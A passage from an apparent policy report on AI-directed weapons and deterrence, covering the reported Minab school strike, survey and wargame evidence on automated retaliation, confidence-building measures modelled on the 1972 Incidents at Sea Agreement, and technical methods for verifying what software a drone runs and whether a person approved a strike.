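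In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He added that the military's use of the model had not broken the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Reports about the cause seem to conflict. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with outdated information. It noted that reviewers who had not compared old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon had relied on outdated data, old satellite images and Maven. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

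Both accounts can be true. A program that works from old records can recommend a school as a target, and an officer who consults the same records can approve it. Even a careful officer who checks a program's proposal against the program's own data does not provide the independent confirmation that radars provide for satellite warnings.

The pace of the campaign is a poor guide to how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent nearly half an hour on each. Outsiders do not know how many reviewers there were. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war.

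American institutions have not settled the matter either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office had referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked out the school. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that commanders had gone months without ordering the stage of the damage assessment that examines the intelligence behind a strike. In July the Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, could say only that he believed a human had made the final call.

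Iranian officers could examine the crater, and perhaps fragments of the missile. The explosion had shown that the payload was not nuclear. But the rubble would have looked the same whether a commander had meant to hit the school, an analyst had trusted an old map, or someone had approved a program's suggestion without looking closely. Iran's response could depend on which of these its leaders believed.

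A rival has to wait half an hour to learn what warhead a missile carries, but the questions about Minab were still unanswered after almost eight months. If a similar error had destroyed a Russian warning radar, leaders in Moscow would have had perhaps days to decide whether Washington had done it deliberately, with less information than Congress had in July.

### What surveys and wargames have found

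*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how people judge automated weapons. It reports three survey experiments in Britain about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country. In one version of the threat, Putin would give the order, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO attack.

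Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving it under Putin's control.

| Question | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
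|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | About 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28% against 26%) |

In the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the two later surveys, which made those surveys harder tests.

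The MPs did not think an automated system was more likely to launch, but they were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive a retreat if a machine had made the threat. The effect is small. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, and the average moved by 0.18 on the survey's seven-point scale.

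The experiments also removed the uncertainty a real rival would face. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about this could weaken the threat, and leave the question to later research. Their results therefore apply to software that a rival knows about.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that RAND published in 2020, used a wargame to examine AI in conventional crises. Players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One game can show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they would happen. In a real crisis, an opponent might also miss a signal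 sent this way, because satellites could not photograph a change in settings.

No published wargame from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested how opponents interpret autonomous weapons. Aquatic Tiger, for instance, instead explored what underwater drones could contribute to a war over Taiwan.

### Whether hidden software can deter

Political scientists often describe a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can see that only one of them is still able to swerve. Automatic retaliation could work in the same way, but Horowitz and colleagues note that automation "resides in software", where a rival cannot see it. A government that adopts it loses its freedom to back down and may gain nothing in return.

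Suspicion alone may still deter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a human leader would carry out a nuclear threat and a 90% chance that an automated system would. If the rival puts the chance that such a system is switched on at q, its overall estimate is

chance of nuclear use = q × 0.90 + (1 − q) × 0.05

With q at 0.2, the estimate is 22%, more than four times the 5% for a human leader alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weak government might want to keep its rivals uncertain. Horowitz and colleagues also think that a country facing an opponent with stronger conventional forces could use such uncertainty to limit the scale of an attack. But a government could get the same effect by hinting at a system it had never built, so rivals have reason to discount the hints.

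The formula also shows the danger of complete secrecy. A rival who has never heard of the system sets q at zero and estimates the risk at 5%. If the system is switched on, the true risk is 90%. Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter, so an American planner who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation could have made this mistake.

Former Soviet officers said Moscow kept quiet about Perimeter because it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, not American ones. If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait when a warning was ambiguous. In this case automation could make a hasty launch less likely even if the other side did not know about it. But with the automation hidden, each side would have to guess how much risk the other was willing to run, and Horowitz and colleagues thought this could itself cause escalation.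 They also expected the riskiest kinds of automation in countries that doubt their arsenals would survive a first strike, where leaders are already quickest to fear an attack.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects further arguments that AI makes escalation more likely. Planners might rely on AI recommendations they cannot examine, and autonomous weapons might react to each other faster than anyone could intervene, in what some writers call a "flash war".

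Uncertainty is probably a weaker deterrent for conventional drones than for nuclear forces, because a worried opponent can destroy the drone at little risk. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American uncrewed aircraft over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the aircraft was lost. *Uncrewed but Confident* (War on the Rocks, 2024) noted that the manoeuvres would have violated a US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the aircraft had carried a crew. Nobody died, and the two countries did not go to war over it. An officer who cannot tell whether an approaching drone is about to attack might reasonably conclude that shooting it down is safer than waiting.

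## Declarations, signals and operating rules for AI-directed weapons

An officer might shoot down an unidentified drone only because its owner has provided no information about it. The owner could promise that people control its weapons, announce where they will operate, mark them, keep them at an agreed distance, answer a hotline or keep nuclear warheads off them. None of this requires showing a rival any software. How much the rival learns depends on what it can check, and governments have so far mostly made promises, which are the hardest to check.

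### What governments have promised

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

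The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American policy at the time went further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the Biden administration also wanted a human "in the loop" for informing and executing such decisions. That would include the officers who judge a warning, but they could still rely on software.

The United States had also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty governments endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. It is not legally binding. Its measures include testing military AI throughout its life and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a provision for nuclear powers to keep humans involved in decisions on nuclear use, but the revised version of November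 2023 omitted it.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025), which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. This is much broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the systems that inform a leader. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) noted in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained.

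The United States therefore voted against a demand for something close to its own stated policy. It had also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats said the broader text risked "creating a global governance regime". A Russian planner can learn from these votes how the US government views UN rules, but very little about who would order an American launch.

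Neither the United States nor Russia softened its position in 2026. UN members held their first meeting devoted to military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the United States had also resisted, and that the outcome left open whether any rules would be binding. On 4 December, 75 states that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI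 use*).

### What a promise is worth

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Horowitz and Scharre for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out a longer list of possible confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce the risk of an unintended war without limiting how many weapons a country may own. Horowitz and Scharre offered the list as ideas for study and did not recommend every item.

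One proposed measure is an agreement among nuclear powers that a human must make every launch decision, which would rule out systems like the Soviet Perimeter. Horowitz and Scharre thought that cheating would do the other parties little harm, because most states would sign only if the promise already matched their procedures. This holds for a state's own safety measures, but a rival's war planners might also rely on the promise. A planner who believed a false promise of human control would underestimate the risk of retaliation as much as one who did not know the automated system existed.

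Horowitz and Scharre accepted that a government that keeps a promise not to automate retaliation might be quicker to launch on a false alarm, because its leaders would fear being killed before they could respond.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of cost. Leaders can make a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, accept a cost at the outset that they will not recover, commit to costs spread over years, or accept an upfront cost that is later partly offset.

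By this standard the Lima statement is weak. It constrains the leaders a little, but an opponent would find a breach hard to prove, so they may never be embarrassed by one. Keeping pilots aboard nuclear bombers is a stronger signal, because it limits how long the aircraft can stay in the air on every mission for as long as the policy lasts, and because foreign officers can see the cockpit.

Unverifiable rules still have some use. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that lying is easier when a technology "provides scant evidence of planned wrongdoing", and easier still when there are no agreed rules that other states can point to when accusing the liar. Officials can also cite a public principle when they argue within their government against a reckless project.

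### How the navies avoided collisions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker scraped hulls with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow, at the summit where they also signed their first agreement limiting strategic arms.

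The agreement set rules for ships operating near each other. A ship following another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Each navy had to warn shipping, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that would endanger vessels or aircraft. After a collision, the two sides had to exchange information through their naval attachés, and officers met every year to review complaints.

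Several features help explain why the agreement lasted. It regulated conduct that the other crew could see and photograph, so neither side needed inspectors. It did not limit the number or type of ships, and complying with it revealed no secrets. Neither navy gained much from a collision. At the annual meetings, officers who understood ship handling could also settle disputes privately, before politicians had to defend anyone in public.

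Horowitz and Scharre referred cautiously to the agreement's "perceived success", because nobody can know how many collisions it prevented. Similar agreements elsewhere have had mixed results. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents between them continued. Agreements between India and China did not prevent the deadly border clashes of 2020, but both armies mostly followed a rule against using firearms, which probably saved lives.

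The Chinese cases suggest that the rules work better when neither side benefits from a dangerous encounter. A government that wants to drive foreign ships out of waters it claims may see a near miss as useful. Even so, some Chinese officers have shown interest in the 1972 agreement as a model. In February 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo cited it in an article calling for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI.

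### Rules for craft without crews

If the 1972 rules had extended to uncrewed craft, they would have covered the American drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a broader "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other after an incident.

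One argument for operating rules is that a rival can observe what a drone does even when the rival cannot read its program. The comparison is with European prize law, which developed from the 12th century to govern warships and privateers that spent long periods beyond the reach of orders. It specified which ships a captain could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat captured crews. A king could tell whether a foreign captain had broken these rules without knowing the captain's thoughts.

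The 1972 agreement left "far enough away" to the captain's judgement, but software would need a specific distance. Suppose two countries agree that no uncrewed aircraft may come within 50 km of the other's warships. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second would need almost 17 minutes to cross that distance, which is long enough for a telephone call. A jet drone at 250 metres per second would need 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Because the rule mainly provides time, it would have to set a greater distance for faster aircraft. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, quoted a Mexican diplomat, Braulio Fausto, who feared that fast AI systems would leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation in a crisis.

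A distance rule also lets each side build up a record. If a rival's drones have passed through many encounters without breaking the rule, statisticians can put a rough ceiling on how often they would break it:

highest plausible violation rate ≈ 3 / number of encounters without a violation

After 300 encounters without a violation, a rival can estimate that the drones break the rule less than about 1% of the time, because drones that broke it more often would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. After 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. A rival cannot build up evidence in this way for a promise of human control. But these estimates assume that the software and the conditions stay the same. If the owner installs a new version, the rival should restart the count at zero, but may not know to do so. The rival also learns little from thousands of peaceful encounters about a version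 that the owner switches on only in war.

A rule is easiest to keep if breaking it hurts the country that breaks it. Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of a government that announces, in effect, that its drones will fire only if fired at first. They suggested that the result could be stable if every government adopted such a policy. That depends on how well each drone recognises an attack. Suppose drones from two countries meet one-on-one ten times a day, and each drone mistakes something harmless for gunfire once in 100,000 meetings. Over a year there would be 7,300 opportunities for a mistake, and about a 7% chance that at least one drone opened fire. The other drone would then shoot back, as its rules allow. The error rate is invented, but a country considering such a policy would need to know the real one.

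Rules also fail if obeying them is too dangerous. Under prize law, a submarine in the First World War had to surface before stopping a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack. Submarine crews soon stopped complying. A drone that had to keep its distance, fly with lights on and broadcast its identity would be an easy target in a war. Governments would therefore probably follow such rules only in peacetime and early in a crisis, when an accidental shooting would matter most.

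Countries could also close some areas to autonomous systems, such as a demilitarised zone or a busy airline route. Horowitz and Scharre noted that the places most in need of such a zone are usually disputed territory, where staying away could look like giving up a claim. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a radar operator can see that an aircraft has entered the zone but not whether software or a distant pilot is flying it. A ban on all uncrewed aircraft would be easier to enforce, but it would also keep out drones that a person controls.

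The idea has not advanced far. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in an expert workshop that followed thought the people there had spent more hours on such measures that day than anyone had ever spent before. No government seems to have signed such an agreement.

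### Markings, notices and telephone calls

Fighter pilots sometimes tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. The signal is believable because the missiles are there. Horowitz and Scharre considered whether governments could similarly use paint, lights or a radio broadcast to indicate how autonomous a drone is. Such a marking could be false, because it doesn't depend on how the drone is built.

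It is also unclear whether a government that lied would overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy. It might mark an autonomous drone as human-controlled to keep opponents calm, or a human-controlled drone as autonomous to deter them. Even an honest marking has military drawbacks, since an opponent who sees "human-controlled" learns that jamming the radio link might stop the attack. If the drone carried on alone after being jammed, the marking would also be wrong. Horowitz and Scharre warned that observers who trust a signal but misunderstand it could be in more danger than those who have no signal.

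A simpler marking would show only which country owns the drone and how to contact its operators. The owner usually has little reason to lie about this in peacetime, because it wants other countries to treat the drone as state property and to call before shooting. The marking would help a defender know whom to call, though it would not show who chose the target.

Launch notices are harder to apply to drones than to missiles. The 1988 agreement works partly because long-range missile launches are rare and satellites detect each one. If a navy flew 100 drones once a day and announced every flight, it would send 36,500 messages a year. A notice giving an area and a range of dates, like those that governments issue to pilots and ships' captains, would be more practical. So would notice of major exercises, on the model of the 1989 agreement on heavy bombers. A rival could then check the dates,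 the place and roughly how many drones took part. It still could not tell whether the drones were practising surveillance or attacks that need no human approval, and a government could use an announced exercise to hide preparations for a real attack.

Direct military contacts would be more useful before a deployment. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that a country sending an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could explain how the vehicle will behave and answer questions. This might prevent a neighbour from mistaking a search pattern for an attack run.

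A hotline is less useful for explaining an incident involving an AI-directed weapon than for explaining a missile launch. A leader who fired a missile knows what it carried, but one whose AI-directed drone hit a command post may need months to find out why, as the aftermath of the Minab school strike suggests. Even a true claim of malfunction could be hard to believe, because a government that had ordered the strike would say the same thing.

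A drone's owner can demonstrate control by turning the drone on request, which is more convincing than an explanation. Suppose a patrol ship detects an approaching drone and calls its owner, who denies any hostile purpose. The ship's officers could ask the owner to turn the drone within two minutes to a heading they choose, perhaps one of eight. If it turns to that heading, someone can probably still control it, because a drone following its own program would match the request by luck at most about one time in eight. A second request would reduce that to about one in 64. The test shows only that the link works at that moment, not whether a person would have to approve an attack or what the drone would do if the link failed. It would not work with a submerged drone out of radio contact.

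The way a country tests its weapons is the nearest public signal of whether their software may behave badly in conditions nobody has tested. Governments could publish their testing procedures without the results, or agree on common standards. A rival could then judge whether the owner takes accidents seriously, but not how a particular drone would react to a sensor reading that its testers never tried. The published procedures or common standards could also help the rival build more reliable weapons. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether an enemy's unreliable weapons are worse than its reliable ones.

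### Keeping nuclear warheads on crewed platforms

Horowitz and Scharre's other nuclear proposal was to ban uncrewed submarines, bombers and other launch platforms that carry nuclear weapons and return to base. The ban would exempt missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which have always travelled to their targets without a crew. As of 2021, they knew of no country that had deployed such a platform, and governments often find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet have.

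Such a ban would assure a neighbour that a drone patrolling near its border for days carries no nuclear weapon. Inspectors could use neutron detectors at the airbase or the pier to check compliance, though the method has the same weaknesses as for missiles.

Agreeing on a definition would be harder than agreeing on inspections. If the B-21, the newest American nuclear bomber, can fly with or without a crew, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard any aircraft able to fly uncrewed would cover it, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept that. A ban on flying uncrewed while carrying nuclear weapons would be acceptable, but a foreign radar operator could not tell whether anyone was in the cockpit. The ban works best for aircraft built without a cockpit, which inspectors can easily recognise.

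Russia's Poseidon raises a similar difficulty. Horowitz and Scharre mentioned it as a weapon that Russia might not want to give up, but their definition would exempt it because it is a one-way torpedo, designed to destroy itself along with its target. A ban using that definition would miss the best-known uncrewed nuclear weapon. Covering Poseidon would require another way to distinguish it from an ordinary nuclear torpedo, probably its enormous range.

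### Which missile measures carry over

The table compares the main measures for conventional missiles with their closest equivalents for AI-directed weapons.

| Measure for missiles | Equivalent for AI-directed weapons | Transfers? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate base | Separate base for drones that may attack without approval | In part | Satellites show the base, but the owner can change the software anywhere |
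| Booster with no nuclear past | Aircraft type never used with nuclear weapons | Yes for payload, no for control | The airframe reveals its history but not its program |
| Shorter range | Shorter range | In part | Fuel limits any drone, but a ship or lorry can carry it closer |
| Path a rival can track and predict | Agreed distances, routes and zones | Yes in peacetime | Radars can check conduct, but a drone can change course at any time |
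| Launch notification | Notice of exercises and areas of operation | In part | There are too many flights to announce each one |
| Shared early-warning data | Shared tracks of uncrewed craft | In part | A track shows where a drone went but not who directed it |
| Hotline | Hotline with the drone's operators | In part | The owner may not know why the software acted |
| Neutron inspection | Neutron inspection of drones | Yes | Software does not affect radiation |
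| Statement that the warhead is conventional | Statement that a person approves each attack | No | Inspectors can test the first claim, but nothing outside the weapon reveals the second |

Range limits can be applied to AI-directed weapons but may not prevent attacks on distant targets, because short-range weapons can be moved close to a target before launch. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries parked near Russian bomber bases, including one in Siberia. Russian officers who judged the danger by the drones' range from Ukraine would have ruled out that attack.

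The type declarations that Acton proposed for missiles and aircraft would have a related problem if applied to AI. The equivalent declaration would list the weapons that can attack without a person's approval. A missile type usually keeps its role for years, and changing that role leaves traces in training, storage and testing. A software update could add a drone to the list or remove it overnight, so the declaration would need a way to show which version of the software each weapon is running.

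## Inspecting the software that directs a weapon

Cloud companies already let customers check which program a rented computer is running. A drone's owner could offer foreign inspectors the same kind of check. The inspectors would also want to know whether a person approved a particular strike, and whether the program will behave as its owner says. Existing methods work well for identifying a program, less well for confirming that a person approved a strike, and hardly at all for predicting behaviour in untested conditions.

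### Committing to a program

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 256 binary digits. Changing one character of the file changes about half of those digits, and nobody has ever found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A government can therefore use a hash to commit itself to a program without showing it:

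1. The owner attaches a long random number to the program file and hashes the two together.
2. It gives the hash to the inspectors, who learn nothing about the program from it.
3. If a dispute arises later, the owner hands over the file and the random number.
4. The inspectors hash them again. If the result matches, the owner has not changed the file since step 2.

The random number prevents a rival from guessing what is in a committed file. Suppose the rival knew everything in a settings file except whether human approval was on or off. Without the random number, the rival could hash both versions and see which one matched the commitment. With 128 random binary digits attached, the rival would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations for each version.

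A trained program consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and may have billions of them. The owner can build a Merkle tree by hashing the weights in blocks, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. To show later that one block in a million belongs to the committed program, the owner needs to reveal only that block and 20 hashes.

A commitment proves that the owner had a certain file on a certain date, but the owner could still load a different program onto the drone.

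### Identifying the program on a drone

Software attestation is evidence of which program a computer is running, usually signed by tamper-resistant hardware. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key inside the processor and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. When the drone starts up, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it. It adds each hash to a running total that only a restart can clear: new total = hash(old total, hash of the next program).
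3. The inspector sends the processor a random number.
4. The processor signs the random number together with the total.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the total with the one that the declared software should produce.

If the owner changes, adds or skips any program, the total comes out differently. The random number stops the owner from replaying a recorded answer.

The inspector has to trust the chip maker. An American drone would probably use a processor from an American company, and a Russian inspector could not rule out that the company had given Washington a copy of the key. The drone's owner could also spend years trying to extract the key in its own laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing. According to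 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody had yet proven hardware-based monitoring at scale, and a well-resourced attacker might compromise some versions.

The signature also covers only one processor. A drone could carry a second computer that takes over after the inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to trace the wiring from the declared processor to the weapon release, and they would see much of the drone's design in the process.

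*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to use secure hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. A draft proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a method meant to work without trusting anyone's chips. The inspected side hashes a record of everything its computers do and keeps the original. The other side later picks random samples of the record, and a sealed system repeats those computations and reports only an answer in an agreed format. The design is for data centres, which stay in one place and have cables that inspectors can tap. On a drone, it could work only with records brought back after a flight.

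### Proving a computation without showing the program

The inspectors might also ask what the program did with a particular image, but running it themselves would give them a copy. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a committed program produced a certain output from a certain input, without revealing the program.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the owner says that table A times table B equals table C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The inspector can choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, multiply B by it, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times the same column, which takes three million multiplications in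 total. If C is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near two billion, a wrong table passes at most about once in two billion tries.

A full proof applies random checks of this kind to the whole computation. The owner commits to the weights and every intermediate result. Hashing those commitments produces the random numbers for the checks, so the owner cannot prepare false results that happen to pass. In a zero-knowledge version, the owner also mixes random values into the answers so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

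The computation needed for these proofs fell sharply in 2026. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, which its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes as a possible tool for checking limits on the pace of AI development. The table compares FlashProve with an earlier system, zkLLM, and with Sable, which another group published the same month.

| System | Model and task | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
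|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights, one run | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

FlashProve's nine seconds is an average, since it handles requests in batches. Its model uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as producing it. Before the first proof, the owner has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources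 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof of this kind needs its own version of the model. AI chips normally round their arithmetic in ways that depend on the hardware and how the work is grouped, so the same input can give slightly different results. Sable uses exact whole-number arithmetic instead. In one test, the converted model's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. An owner who wanted to prove what a weapon's software did would have to install the exact version and repeat its testing.

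Each system also has gaps that a suspicious inspector would notice. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a stretch of text. Sable checks the whole reply, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimated that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Anthropic wrote its main security guarantees in a form a computer can check, but warned that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code might not match exactly.

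*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the zkLLM timings, describes a faster method whose proofs an inspector can check in about 12 milliseconds. The method relies on both cryptography and an assumption about how clearly the internal values of different models differ. Owners may eventually be able to prove how they trained a program too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested such proofs on models of up to 13 billion weights, and the proving work for one 512-token check took 131 seconds on the largest.

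A drone's image-recognition program may be much smaller than these models. If generating a proof took 70 times as long as running the program, a proof for a one-hour flight would take almost three days on similar hardware, but one for the ten seconds before a missile release would take about twelve minutes. The ratio comes from language models on data-centre chips, so it is only a rough guide.

The proof would show that the program gave a certain answer for a certain image, but not that the drone's camera had taken the image or that the drone had acted on the answer. An owner could give a valid proof that its program did not target a school, using a photograph from another day.

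Assessments of how ready these methods are conflict less than they seem to. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that current methods could prove which version of a model is running. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* on 1 December 2026 that the tools for checking a treaty were not ready to deploy. The workshop was considering developers who want to show customers that nobody has tampered with a model, whereas treaty verification has to detect cheating by a government.

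Most research on verifying AI agreements covers large computing centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale computing, so that none is left over for forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that model test results are authentic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, the kinds a small drone is likely to carry.

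### Sealed records of who approved a strike

Even a proof of exactly what a program computed would not show whether a person approved the attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, worked on this problem for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, because a weapon that already finds and tracks targets might need only a software switch to attack them unaided. They proposed collecting evidence about each use of force instead:

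1. The operator and the commander hold physical keys that carry their identity codes, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The control console saves the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, hashes the last stretch of this record and adds the time. The result is a use-of-force identifier.
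4. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and records its time. It also receives the identifier from the console.
5. The state keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the identifiers from the boxes at intervals.
6. If another country alleges that a weapon attacked on its own, the organisation asks for the record, hashes it and compares the result with the identifier.

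The inspectors hold no images or tactics unless a dispute arises, and the state cannot edit the record once the identifier exists. Each identifier includes a time, so anyone who stole the identifiers would at least learn when and how often a country's weapons had fired, although Gubrud and Altmann thought a thief would get only "strings of gibberish".

The link to a particular person is the weakest part, as Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged. A digital signature shows only that someone or something used a key. An operator might leave the key in the console all day, or a program might use it in the operator's place. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a device that checks for a live person before it signs a file. *NovaFabric* (2026), on a recorder for AI agents, notes that the link between a key and a person is only as strong as the operator's own list of who holds which key. In a war, the state under suspicion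 would keep that list.

The state could also omit records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that every record an inspector receives can be authentic even if the set is incomplete, and argues that the checking software must run outside the operator's systems. For a drone, inspectors can check completeness by counting missiles. If it took off with four and landed with one, they should find three identifiers.

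Gubrud and Altmann argued that a commander must do more than press a button, and must have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. A sealed record would let investigators see what was on the operator's screen and how long the operator looked at it. Such a record from the strike on the school at Minab might have shown whether the approving officer had a recent photograph of the site, but it would not have explained why an analyst's note from 2019 never reached the people choosing the targets.

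### One drone from declaration to audit

The following protocol, which no government has adopted, illustrates how these techniques could work together for a single drone. Part of it follows *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes registering each autonomous military system along with the state of its model, tying the weapon's legal review to that model state, and having the system return signed records when it reconnects.

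1. **Declaration.** The owner registers drone 17 with a treaty organisation and deposits a hash of its software. The software includes a settings file that forbids weapon release without approval. Each update needs a new hash and a new review.
2. **Inspection.** Inspectors take a neutron reading, trace the wiring from the declared processor to the weapon release, fit a glass box and seal the compartment.
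3. **Software check.** They send the processor a random number and compare its signed reply with the declaration. From then on, the glass box logs the software total at every restart.
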